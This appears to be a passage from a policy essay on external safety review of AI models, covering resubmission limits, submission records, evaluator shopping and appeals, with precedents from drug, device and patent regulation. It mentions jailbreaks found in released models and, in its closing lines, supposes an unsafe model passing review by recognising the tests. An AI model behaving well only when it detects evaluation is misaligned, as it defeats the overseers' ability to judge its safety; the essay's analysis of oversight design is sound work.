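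A fixed pass mark is therefore less strict than it appears. If the reviewer's measurement errors are normally distributed, a model with a 1.1% chance of passing is about 2.3 standard deviations below the pass mark. A reviewer who wants to keep out everything below a given quality must set the mark that far above the quality. Zhang and colleagues call this difference the resubmission gap. They also find that borderline papers cause much of the reviewing work because their authors keep resubmitting them, and that keeping past reviews can reduce this work without lowering quality.

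The two models imply that a limit on attempts matters most when reviewers don't remember earlier ones. But neither model includes a developer that learns to pass the test without making its AI system safer.

### Caps, fees, waits and material changes

A reviewer could use any of four rules to discourage weak resubmissions.

| Rule | Effect on a weak resubmission | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on attempts | Blocks it once the developer has used them all | Also blocks a safe model whose reviewers made mistakes |
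| Rising fees | Small, unless the fee is large compared with the value of release | Hardest on small developers |
| Waiting period | Delays the income from release | Delays genuine fixes too |
| Required material change | Turns it away before a full review | Someone has to judge what is material |

The second model gives a rough idea of how large a fee would have to be. Suppose the full release is worth $100 million and the restricted one $10 million. A fee of $1 million per attempt raises the minimum chance of success that makes another attempt worthwhile from 1.1% to 2.2%. The patent office's $2,860 fee would make almost no difference. A wait long enough to halve the value of release raises that minimum from 1.1% to 5.3%, and the resubmission gap falls from about 2.3 standard deviations to 1.6. A developer also loses more from a wait when the model is worth more.

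Fees are more useful for paying reviewers. Frakes and Wasserman suggest charging repeat applicants the full cost of examination, so that the patent office can afford to keep rejecting their applications. But a reviewer's income shouldn't depend on the verdict. In 2023 the patent office got 54.9% of its patent revenue from renewal fees, which only successful applicants pay. An AI evaluator that earned most of its income after approval would have a similar reason to approve. Fees can also be slow to change. David Kappos, a former director of the patent office, told Congress in *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (2026) that the office's full fee-setting process generally takes about two years, by which time an AI developer may have replaced its models several times.

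Fast releases also weaken a cap. If a developer gets three attempts per model and produces a new model every month, it gets three new attempts every month. The patent rules of 2007 avoided this by counting across a whole family of applications. An AI evaluator could count attempts to answer the same objection across model versions. But where review is voluntary, a developer that has used up its attempts can release the model anyway, and the evaluator loses the chance to check whether the last version was better.

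By the end of a sixty-day waiting period, the developer may have a successor ready and no further interest in the old version. That does no harm if the objection carries over to the successor, but a waiting period shouldn't delay repairs to a model the public is already using. When AISI reports a jailbreak in a released model, users are safer if OpenAI can submit a new safeguard the next day.

Requiring a material change is the best first filter because it directly addresses the reason for a limit, which is that developers can easily reword a rejected submission and try again. It also lets a developer whose reviewer was wrong resubmit the same model, since new evidence can count as a material change. Comparing two submissions part by part takes much less time than testing a model again, which matters when there are few evaluators. The patent office's 2006 proposal went too far by requiring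 applicants to explain why they couldn't have supplied the new material earlier. A developer that forgot to run an important test should still be able to run it and resubmit.

The filter won't stop a developer that makes a small real change every week. Waiting periods could address this if they started after the second failed attempt to answer an objection and grew with each further failure. Early reviews of unfinished models shouldn't count as failures, or developers would again have a reason to delay them. With these two rules, a fixed cap on attempts would add little and could shut out a safe model.

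### When the reviewer runs out of time

A review deadline can undo all of this if the developer may release its model when the reviewer misses the deadline. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed federal legislation that would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend mitigations but not block a model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

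In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. Deadlines are still useful, because without one a slow agency could hold up a safe model without ever giving a reason. OpenAI would also introduce the requirement only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, but enough capacity for first submissions may not be enough for resubmissions.

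Suppose five developers each submit one model and CAISI can finish four reviews within the deadline. One model goes unreviewed. If every developer also submits a revised version, six of the ten submissions go unreviewed, even though nobody set out to overwhelm the agency. A developer that did want to avoid review could submit more versions than CAISI had time to test. OpenAI proposes clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation, which would keep trivial updates out of the queue, but it doesn't specify what the thresholds should be.

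Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The case for this is stronger after an objection, because the resubmitted model already has a finding against it. When a reviewer misses the deadline for a first submission, nobody has yet found anything wrong with the model, and De Mooy's proposal to let the developer go ahead is at least defensible. But if CAISI reported in March that a model's safeguards failed against a certain kind of attack, and hasn't had time to test the new version by the end of April, the March finding is still the latest outside evidence about those safeguards.

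## Records of earlier submissions, and changing evaluators

If CAISI finds a weakness in March, the finding helps in April only if the April reviewer knows about it. That reviewer may be new, or may work for a different evaluator that the developer has since chosen. In the earlier example, an unchanged model that failed once and then passed was eight times as likely to be unsafe as one that passed the first time. A reviewer who didn't know about the failure couldn't take this into account. A submission record, which contains a developer's submissions along with the objections raised and the answers given, would preserve that information. Reviewers also need a copy of the developer's earlier claims to hold the developer to them, and the record would provide one.

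### What to write down

A reviewer who wants to compare a resubmission with its predecessors needs eight kinds of entry.

| Entry | What to store | What a later reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Version name, and a hash of the model, its system prompt and its safeguard settings | Whether this is the system that an earlier reviewer examined |
| Claims | Exact wording, with deployment conditions and thresholds | Whether the developer has narrowed or dropped a claim |
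| Evidence | All results, including failed runs | Whether the developer has selected the good ones |
| Objections | The reviewer's reasons, and the version they concern | What to test again |
| Answers | The developer's reply to each objection, including any disagreement | Whether an objection is still open |
| Changes made | Retraining, new safeguards and new access rules, with dates | Whether a change bears on the objection |
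| Tests used | Methods, number of attempts, and which items the developer has seen | Which tests still count as withheld |
| Withdrawals | Date, and the reviewer's findings up to then | Whether the developer left to avoid an objection |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a different code. It identifies a model more reliably than a version name, because a developer can alter a model and keep the name. Hashes would also help check settings. The GPT-5.5 safeguards that OpenAI gave AISI for a final check had a configuration error, and comparing hashes could have shown that they differed from the intended version. But a hash can't show whether a difference matters, because it changes after an extra comma in the system prompt as well as after a month of retraining.

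The record should include withdrawals because an applicant that expects a refusal can withdraw before receiving one. *New drug submissions in Canada* covers 272 new active substances that Health Canada, the country's drug regulator, considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. The regulator approved 257. Companies withdrew 14 submissions, 11 of them after Health Canada had found deficiencies that would have prevented approval. Only two submissions ended with a formal notice of non-compliance, so a record of formal refusals alone would have missed most of the objections.

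The record should also note which reviews were early ones of unfinished models, so that a later reviewer doesn't count them as failed attempts at release.

### Why the developer shouldn't be the only keeper

The developer already has most of the documents, so it could keep the record most easily. But companies tend to leave a lot out when they describe their own rejections.

In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA published a study in the *BMJ* of 61 rejection letters the agency sent between August 2008 and June 2013. The letters were confidential, so each company could decide what to tell the public. The researchers split the letters into 687 statements of a problem and checked whether each appeared in the company's press release. According to Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*, 93 of them (14%) did. The share was similar for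 problems with safety (15%) and effectiveness (16%).

Companies were more open about the most expensive problems. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and companies mentioned the request in press releases for 19 of them. But in seven letters the FDA reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this in its press release.

The 14% figure probably makes companies look worse than they were. It counts a minor labelling problem the same as a failed trial, and nobody expects a press release to list everything, but leaving out the deaths is much harder to excuse.

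Companies disclosed even less about refuse-to-file letters, which the FDA sends when it finds an application too deficient to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants had disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 5% of the reasons in them.

These studies concern what companies told investors and the public, not regulators. A developer would presumably be more careful with a record that an official might check. It would still have a motive to give its next evaluator a flattering version, so the evaluator that raised the objections should keep its own copy. Evaluators can close or lose a contract, so a government agency should also keep a copy if any agency has the authority to do so.

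Developers also need a way to correct the record, since reviewers make mistakes. A correction should appear beside the original entry instead of replacing it, so that later reviewers can tell which decisions relied on the mistake.

Not everyone should be able to read everything:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Current evaluator and responsible agency | The whole record |
| Developer | Everything except withheld test items |
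| A new evaluator | The whole record, once it has agreed to the same confidentiality and security rules |
| Public | The fact and outcome of each review, with a summary of objections and answers |

### Publishing objections without giving away secrets

The FDA's recent attempt to publish its rejection letters shows how hard the last row of that table can be. *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (Clinical Research News, 2015) pointed out that the European Medicines Agency already had to publish its reasons for refusing a drug. In 2010, the FDA's transparency task force had proposed releasing the letters, but drug companies objected that they contained confidential business information, and the agency didn't act.

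On 10 July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 letters in a public database. According to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, they all concerned products that the FDA later approved, and it had already published most of them elsewhere. That September it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly, with company names but without trade secrets.

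The FDA kept the promise for about seven months. On 20 April 2026 an unnamed drug company asked the agency to warn companies before publishing a letter and give them ten days to contest it, BioSpace reported. The agency stopped publishing letters that month but didn't confirm this until July, then posted 14 more a few days later. A government spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency would continue to publish "appropriately redacted" letters. The agency repeated its commitment to openness in October in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). On 12 November it appeared to have paused publication again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

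One problem is legal, as the lawyers Dickos and Butler (2026) explain in *CRL Release Update*. The FDA had long treated letters about unapproved drugs as exempt from disclosure, and it changed its position without the usual notice or request for public comment. The FDA now plans a rule to allow publication, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*.

The other problem is staff time. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the head of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, quotes Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who had considered publishing the letters. Gottlieb wrote that the obstacle was always the "people power" needed to redact them, not the industry's objections.

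An AI evaluator can deal with both problems before a review begins. The agreement can state what the evaluator will publish, and the developer can mark trade secrets in each document when submitting it, so that nobody has to search for them later. Ten days to contest a publication also seems fair, provided that the evaluator has the final say, which METR didn't have over its gpt-oss review.

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act is similar. It would require the largest developers to publish each outside assessment within thirty days. They could redact it only as far as reasonably necessary, and would have to describe and justify what they removed. If an official thought a redaction too broad, the under secretary in charge could read the full report and decide within another thirty days. The government's copies and supporting materials would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

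A working jailbreak is a more dangerous part of the record than trade secrets, because attackers can use it until the developer blocks it, and perhaps afterwards if the next model has the same weakness. The main record can describe the type of attack and how often it worked, while the exact method stays in a restricted annex for testers who need to repeat it. Withheld test items can go in a separate annex that the developer can't open.

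Secrecy rules can also prevent an evaluator from keeping records. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework proposes barring evaluators from copying, retaining or disclosing confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size. The FRONTIER Act would require both the developer and the evaluator to keep each unredacted assessment and its supporting materials for at least five years. The bill's rule is better for resubmissions, because an evaluator that keeps nothing can't compare the next submission with the last. If some material is too sensitive to leave the developer's offices, the developer can store it there and give the evaluator a hash, which a later reviewer can use to confirm that the material hasn't been altered.

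### When reviewers remember too well

Knowing about an earlier rejection can also make reviewers unfair. In *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues tested this on 133 inexperienced reviewers, mostly students and recent graduates of leading American universities. Each reviewed one of 19 machine-learning papers. A random half saw a note on the first page that NeurIPS, a leading conference, had rejected the paper, while the other half reviewed the same papers without it.

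Reviewers who saw the note gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). On five-point scales, they scored quality 0.46 points lower and clarity 0.44 points lower. Their originality scores were also lower, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

At least part of this effect looks like bias. Some of it could be sensible, because a rejection by competent reviewers is evidence that a paper has faults, but that doesn't explain the effect on clarity well, since reviewers can judge clarity by reading the paper. The experiment can't show whether experienced reviewers would react the same way. Its note about the rejection also left out the reasons, which a good submission record would include so that the reviewer could check whether each objection still applied.

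A safety reviewer might mistakenly count a failure twice, first as evidence about the model and then as a reason to read the new results harshly. In the earlier example, counting the failure twice would raise the estimated chance that the model is unsafe from 18% to 68%.

Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that conferences could hide a paper's history until reviewers have formed their own opinion. In 2017 AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, obtained reviews from some earlier conferences and showed them to senior committee members only after the first round of reviewing. A safety evaluator could do the same with one team member. That person would read the new submission and write down a provisional verdict, then read the record of earlier submissions and explain any change of mind.

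Disclosure can still distort the second verdict. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which medical researchers scored grant applications and then saw random scores presented as those of other reviewers. 47% of the researchers changed their own scores, in all but one case towards the scores they saw. The blind reader should therefore see the earlier objections and evidence before learning the earlier verdict, and the provisional verdict should stay on file.

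A blind reading is most useful when the decision depends on judgement, such as whether an argument is convincing. It adds little when the objection was that a particular jailbreak works, because testers can try the jailbreak again. They need the record from the start to do that. A blind reading also requires a reviewer who hasn't heard about the rejection, who would have been hard to find after the government forced Fable 5 offline. There are so few qualified evaluators that they shouldn't spend their time reading every minor update twice.

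### Taking the application elsewhere

EU law on medical devices tries to stop manufacturers from escaping a refusal by changing reviewers. Most devices with more than minimal risk need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to check products. Article 53 of the Medical Device Regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, sets three rules for manufacturers:

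- They may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment.
- They must declare whether they withdrew an application from another notified body before it decided.
- They must provide information about any earlier application for the same assessment that another notified body refused.

When a manufacturer withdraws before a decision, the notified body must inform all other notified bodies through a shared electronic system, so a new reviewer doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer to disclose the withdrawal.

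The EU's AI Act has similar rules for some high-risk AI systems. Under Annex VII, applicants must declare in writing that they haven't lodged the same application with another notified body. Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell one another about certificates and approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. Unlike the device rules, Article 45 doesn't expressly cover applications that a developer withdraws before a decision.

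Annex VII also requires a material change if a system fails because of its training data. The developer must retrain the system before applying again, and the notified body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data.

Developers won't need these assessments until the Act's high-risk duties begin. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Even then, developers can assess most of the listed uses themselves. Neither provision covers general-purpose models, which have separate rules and no notified bodies. A developer whose frontier model fails one outside review can therefore take it to another evaluator without telling anyone.

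AI safety reviewers should copy the rule that applicants must declare earlier refusals and withdrawals, but not the ban on parallel applications. Parallel reviews are useful because different testers find different weaknesses, and AISI and four private organisations all tested GPT-5.6. They are a problem only if the developer can publish the best verdict and hide the others. If three evaluators each had an independent 5% chance of passing an unsafe model, the chance that at least one would pass it would be about 14%. Requiring the developer to disclose every verdict would address this and keep the extra tests.

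### Evidence that companies shop for verdicts

Evaluator shopping means choosing or changing evaluators to get a favourable verdict. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) predicts it will happen under Illinois's AI safety law, which has AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors would then compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Companies in other industries have chosen and paid their own auditors for decades.

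In financial auditing, British companies seem to have shopped successfully for favourable reports. *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (Clive Lennox, 2000) estimated that they would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. Lennox argued that researchers should use this comparison rather than look at whether reports improve after a change, which they usually don't, even though companies that receive a critical report change auditors more often than others. The estimate depends on a statistical model, since nobody can observe the report a company would have got from the auditor it didn't use.

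Bond issuers likewise choose and pay the agencies that rate their debt. Becker and Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), found that as Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default.

Researchers disagree about how much ratings shopping contributed to the inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers had picked the most lenient agency. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that among top-rated slices of bundled debt, those rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one. They attributed the inflation mainly to catering, in which an agency relaxes its judgement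 to keep up with a more lenient competitor.

Catering would be harder to detect than shopping in AI review because the developer never has to change evaluators. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its conclusions without being asked.

The evidence from medical devices is weaker. The European Commission (2012) found substantial differences in how countries interpreted and applied the device rules governing Europe's roughly 80 notified bodies. Such differences give manufacturers a reason to shop but don't prove that any did. The scandal that prompted the criticism wasn't a case of shopping either, because the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had apparently filled breast implants with industrial silicone, contrary to the approval it already had. In the same year, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented hip implant with serious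 design flaws and found notified bodies prepared to approve it. Their investigation showed that a lenient reviewer was available, but it didn't establish how often real manufacturers looked for one.

The market for AI evaluation is too new for similar studies. Developers have few evaluators to choose from, which limits shopping around for now but makes each evaluator more dependent on its few customers. Six American companies have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, which will give developers more choice.

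### Rules for changing and paying evaluators

The least burdensome remedy is to make developers disclose a change of evaluator. American securities rules already require similar disclosure from listed companies that change auditors. Within four business days, the company must report the change, any recent critical opinion from the old auditor, and any disagreements the two had. The old auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. The company must also disclose whether it consulted the new auditor beforehand about the opinion that auditor might give.

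An AI developer could do all this in a page or two. Some changes of evaluator are innocent, such as when a developer needs a biology specialist or its old evaluator is too busy, and a short explanation would usually be enough. The new evaluator should get the full submission record before it starts, with permission to speak to the old one. However, disclosure can't prevent a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator in the first place, and it doesn't reduce catering.

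Random assignment addresses both problems. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Suppose one evaluator passes 5% of unsafe models and another passes 20%. Developers that can choose will prefer the second. If each evaluator is equally likely to be assigned, an unsafe model has a 12.5% chance of passing, which is below 20% but still well above 5%. The larger benefit may come later, because evaluators can no longer win customers by being lenient.

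A random draw needs several evaluators that can do the same job. METR and Apollo Research specialise in different risks, so assigning one of them at random to test for scheming would make little sense. The developer would also have to give an organisation it didn't choose access to its most valuable technology. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators that have access to models without safeguards to secure those models in proportion to the harm a theft could cause. This may exclude small organisations unless someone helps them pay for security.

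Under pooled funding, another of Anthropic's suggestions, developers pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so a developer can no longer threaten to withhold the fee. But a developer that chooses its own evaluators can still withhold future access, so pooled funding works best with random assignment.

The best evidence for combining them comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors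 more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Measurements of chimney smoke are also much easier to repeat than measurements of an AI model's safety, where two competent teams may disagree about what to measure. The experiment still provides stronger evidence than the studies of auditing and credit ratings, because factories were assigned to the new system at random.

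The FRONTIER Act contains parts of these remedies. Under the July text, the largest developers would still choose their own independent verification organisation, but the Commerce Department would license these organisations and set rules on conflicts of interest. The department could order an extra assessment to check a finding, much as the second team checked findings in Gujarat. An organisation could lose its licence if it verified models that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice.

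The bill would also create much of a submission record. The verification organisation would report its findings to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have fourteen days to tell the organisation what it was doing about each recommendation, and the organisation would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The department would receive this judgement, but the bill doesn't require the developer to send the department its reply.

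Five years is long enough to keep assessments of most AI models, but people can use an open-weight model indefinitely. The bill already has a better rule for its separate audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. A developer must keep those audits for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The provisions on verification organisations have no specific rule for replacing one. The department would eventually learn of a change, because the developer must name its current organisation after each assessment, but it might not learn why the developer had left the old one. A new organisation could ask for the old reports, but nobody would have to hand them over unprompted. The department could use its power to make further rules and require prompt notice of a change, a letter from the outgoing organisation and a transfer of the whole record.

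## Appeals when the developer says the reviewer was wrong

A developer may also leave an evaluator because it thinks the evaluator made a mistake and sees no other way to challenge it. An appeals process would let the developer challenge the mistake without leaving. When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, the company had no established way to appeal, so it argued its case in public statements and talks with officials.

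### Why appeals and resubmissions need separate routes

An appeal concerns whether the reviewer judged the existing record correctly, while a resubmission concerns whether the system is acceptable now. If a developer brings new test results to an appeal and wins, nobody can tell whether the reviewer had made a mistake or the new results were convincing. This matters because a reviewer who made a mistake may have repeated it in other reviews, while one who rejected weak evidence did the job properly. The developer also bypasses the person who knows the case best and would most easily notice if only the wording had changed.

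The FDA's guidance on drug appeals, *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), bars companies from including any new information in an appeal. Even a new analysis of old data counts as new, because the first official might have decided differently after seeing it. The company has to send such material to the original reviewers first. Golden (2020), in *Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration*, reports that new information accounted for 44% of the appeals that the FDA's main drug centre refused to hear between 2003 and 2014. In another 28%, the company hadn't first asked the original reviewers to reconsider.

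An AI evaluator could adopt the same rule. Suppose the evaluator's logs show that its testers accidentally left a password exposed on a practice network, and the reviewer overlooked this. The developer should appeal, since the evidence is already in the record. If the developer repeats the test without the exposed password and the model fails to break in, the developer should resubmit, because the evaluator hasn't seen that result.

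### How four appeal systems work

Drug, device and patent applicants can all appeal inside the office that refused them.

| Route | Who decides | New evidence | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, drugs | The next manager up, then higher managers if the company appeals again | No | Goal of 30 days for a response at each level |
| FDA, devices | The next supervisor, with an outside panel for some scientific disputes | No | 30 days to appeal the most important decisions, 60 for others |
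| European Medicines Agency | The same committee, led by different members | No | 15 days to give notice, 60 to give grounds, then 60 for the committee |
| US patents | At least three judges of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board | Almost never | None for the decision |

#### Who decides

The FDA's managers know the science and can act quickly, but they supervise the people whose decisions they are judging. The centre denied 84% of the drug appeals it agreed to hear. Companies took 29 appeals beyond the first level, and higher managers fully reversed the lower-level decision only once. These figures could mean that the reviewers were usually right or that managers were reluctant to overrule them. They also leave out some partial successes. Golden quotes industry lawyers who have seen companies lose an appeal and still get an easier path to approval.

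The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, appoints new rapporteurs, the committee members who lead an assessment, for an appeal. But the whole committee votes again, and most of its members have already voted on the case. The patent board is more separate, since its judges don't supervise examiners.

An AI evaluator with a few dozen staff is too small to send appeals up through levels of management, as the FDA does. It could instead send them to a small panel drawn from other evaluators and chosen by someone other than the developer. Panel members would need access to the full submission record, under the same security rules as the first reviewer.

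#### Deference to the first reviewer

The patent board takes a fresh look at each finding the applicant disputes. American courts defer much more to agencies, and usually overturn a decision only if it is arbitrary or breaks the law.

An AI appeal panel can settle questions of fact itself, such as whether the testers counted two successful attacks or three. On questions of judgement, such as whether an argument is convincing, it should step in only if the reviewer ignored evidence or gave reasons that don't support the verdict. Otherwise an appeal would just be a second opinion, which would give developers with weak cases a good reason to appeal.

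A patent applicant who loses at the patent office can get something close to a second opinion by suing the office in a federal trial court. The Supreme Court held in *Kappos v. Hyatt* (2012) that the applicant may bring new evidence, and that the judge must then decide the disputed facts anew. A trial may suit a patent, which lasts twenty years, but it would take too long for an AI model that its developer will replace within months.

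#### Time limits and reasons

The FDA aims to respond to appeals within 30 days, but the 30 days start again after a meeting with the company, a request for clarification or a consultation with outside experts. The median response time was 30 days for appeals that stopped at one level, 211 days for those that went to two and 256 days for those that went to three. One level of appeal is therefore probably enough for AI review.

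The FDA's official normally replies in writing, and should explain any refusal and, where possible, suggest what the company could do next. Since 2012, Congress has also required the agency to summarise its scientific reasons for important device decisions, along with any significant disagreement among its staff and how it resolved it. A few years earlier, the FDA had cleared a knee implant without such a summary.

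### The Menaflex knee implant

Menaflex was a crescent of cow collagen that surgeons put into the knee to repair a torn meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the joint. Its maker, ReGen Biologics, began a trial in the 1990s comparing it with the usual operation, which removes the damaged part. The FDA's reviewers concluded that the early results didn't show an advantage. The FDA's internal investigation, *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009), describes what happened next.

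#### Repeated refusals

In December 2005 ReGen filed a 510(k) submission arguing that Menaflex was substantially equivalent to surgical meshes already on the market. The FDA usually asked for more information before rejecting a submission, but it rejected this one in February 2006 without doing so. Five days later its reviewers met with the company and didn't mention the rejection, apparently because they couldn't confirm that the rejection letter had arrived. ReGen's staff found the letter when they got back to their office.

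The agency withdrew that refusal, asked its questions, and refused again in July. The reviewers were concerned, among other things, that no mesh the FDA had cleared had to withstand forces like those in the knee. ReGen appealed. In November the director of the responsible office upheld the refusal but, over the reviewers' objections, invited a new submission with a revised description of the implant's use.

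The FDA refused the new submission in August 2007. A year after surgery, patients with the implant had more meniscus tissue than the agency assumed for the comparison group, but the trial showed no difference in pain or function.

#### Outside pressure

This time ReGen didn't use the standard appeal. Members of Congress began calling the FDA about the device in December 2007, and the agency's director of legislation later described the pressure as the most extreme he had seen. In January 2008 the FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, met with the company, which complained of unfair treatment.

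One of ReGen's complaints had merit. The reviewers had compared Menaflex with the usual operation, but the FDA's own lawyers advised that the law required a comparison with existing devices and found no legal basis for demanding proof that patients would benefit. An ordinary appeal could have settled this point and left the scientific questions to the reviewers. Instead, ReGen and the agency spent months negotiating a special procedure, from which ReGen wanted to exclude the office that had rejected Menaflex. Eventually Daniel Schultz, who ran the FDA's device centre, suggested a third submission limited to long-standing injuries, for which ReGen's consultants considered the evidence strong.

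ReGen filed it in July 2008, and the reviewers again recommended refusal. Schultz then called a panel of outside experts. After ReGen alleged bias, he barred the reviewers from speaking at the meeting, and senior officials apparently replaced the lead reviewer's draft questions for the panel. The commissioner wanted the meeting held in about half the usual time. ReGen's materials for the panel no longer limited the implant to long-standing injuries.

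The panel generally considered Menaflex as safe as the meshes and about as effective. The reviewers got two days to reconsider, and all still recommended refusal. On 18 December 2008 Schultz cleared the implant for recent injuries as well as old ones. His explanation, dated two days later, didn't address the reviewers' concerns.

#### The FDA investigates itself

In March 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lobbying had influenced the clearance, and senators demanded answers. The FDA's investigators found no sign that anyone had told the reviewers to change their recommendations. They also could not establish that pressure had decided the outcome, partly because Schultz had recorded so little of his reasoning. They concluded that he was entitled to overrule his staff, but only for legitimate reasons that he had adequately explained.

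The investigators also criticised the agency for never looking into ReGen's claims of unfair treatment. They attributed the incidents to mistakes and poor communication. But because nobody had checked at the time, officials kept making concessions to a company that might have been right, and critics saw those concessions as favouritism. The FDA report's advice is to "use the procedures that exist", since people will question every departure from them in a controversial case.

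#### Rescission and the court ruling

Menaflex stayed on the market while the FDA reconsidered, according to BioCentury's *FDA to reevaluate Menaflex approval process* (2009). A new review team decided the device wasn't equivalent to the meshes. A second expert panel considered it generally safe but had some doubts about whether it worked. In March 2011 the agency rescinded the clearance.

ReGen sued but went bankrupt during the case, and its successor, Ivy Sports Medicine, took its place. Ivy lost in the trial court, but in *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell* (2014) the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the FDA had used the wrong procedure. Congress had given the agency a way to reclassify devices, with public notice and a chance to comment, so it couldn't rely on an implied power to correct its own mistakes. Judge Pillard dissented, arguing that Congress had designed reclassification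 for new information about a device, not for decisions that were wrong from the start. She objected that the ruling would leave a mistaken clearance in place unless the agency took "the long way around".

The Menaflex case shows how hard it can be to undo a wrong approval. The FDA needed 27 months to withdraw the clearance and eventually lost in court because of how it had done so, though the majority didn't decide whether Menaflex worked or whether the FDA should have cleared it. An AI evaluator should therefore state, before it approves anything, how and on what grounds it can withdraw an approval.

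### Appeals correct only one kind of mistake

ReGen could appeal against a refusal, but the FDA's reviewers had no comparable way to contest the clearance. A group of FDA employees eventually wrote to President Obama. Under the agency's guidance on drug appeals, too, the FDA will rarely hear an appeal from anyone except the applicant. An appeal can therefore turn a refusal into an approval but almost never the reverse.

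Suppose that 20 of 100 submissions are unsafe and the reviewer gets 10% of cases wrong. The reviewer wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 safe systems and wrongly approves 2 of the 20 unsafe ones. Suppose also that developers appeal all 26 rejections to a panel that gets 10% of cases wrong, independently of the reviewer. On average, the panel approves 7.2 of the 8 safe systems and 1.8 of the 18 unsafe ones.

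| Rule | Safe systems rejected | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 8 | 2 |
| One panel can overturn a rejection | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Two panels must both agree to overturn it | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| One panel rehears every case, approvals included | 8 | 2 |

With one panel, total mistakes fall from 10 to 4.6, but the number of unsafe systems released almost doubles. One in five systems approved on appeal is unsafe, compared with 2.7% of those approved the first time, because the panel's approval only cancels out the reviewer's rejection and returns the risk to its level before any review.

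In the last row, a single panel rehears everything, so its verdict replaces the reviewer's, and a panel that is no more accurate makes just as many mistakes. Letting critics appeal against every approval would therefore not reduce mistakes by itself. A narrower right to a second look, for reviewers whose superiors overrule them, is more useful. Menaflex's reviewers would presumably have used it.

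#### What a wrong release costs

In this example, one panel approves four safe systems on appeal for every unsafe one it lets through. Appeals therefore do more good than harm only if releasing an unsafe system is less than four times as bad as blocking a safe one.

The four-to-one ratio comes from the mix of submissions, which has four safe systems for every unsafe one. It doesn't depend on the panel's mistakes being independent of the reviewer's. If the panel repeated half of the reviewer's errors while still being wrong 10% of the time overall, wrongful rejections would fall only to 4 and wrongful approvals would rise only to 3, so appeals would still correct four wrongful rejections for each wrongful approval they added. The ratio improves if developers mostly appeal when they have a good case. If they appealed against all the wrongful rejections but only half of the justified ones, it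 would be eight to one.

Rescuing four safe systems for every unsafe one released is a good trade-off when a model's worst likely failure is rude or useless answers, but not when the model might help someone kill thousands of people. In that case, requiring two panels to agree makes more sense. If their mistakes were independent, they would rescue 36 safe systems for every unsafe one released. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be entirely independent, since both panels read the same record. If an unsafe model had behaved well because it recognised most of the tests, that record might mislead both panels.

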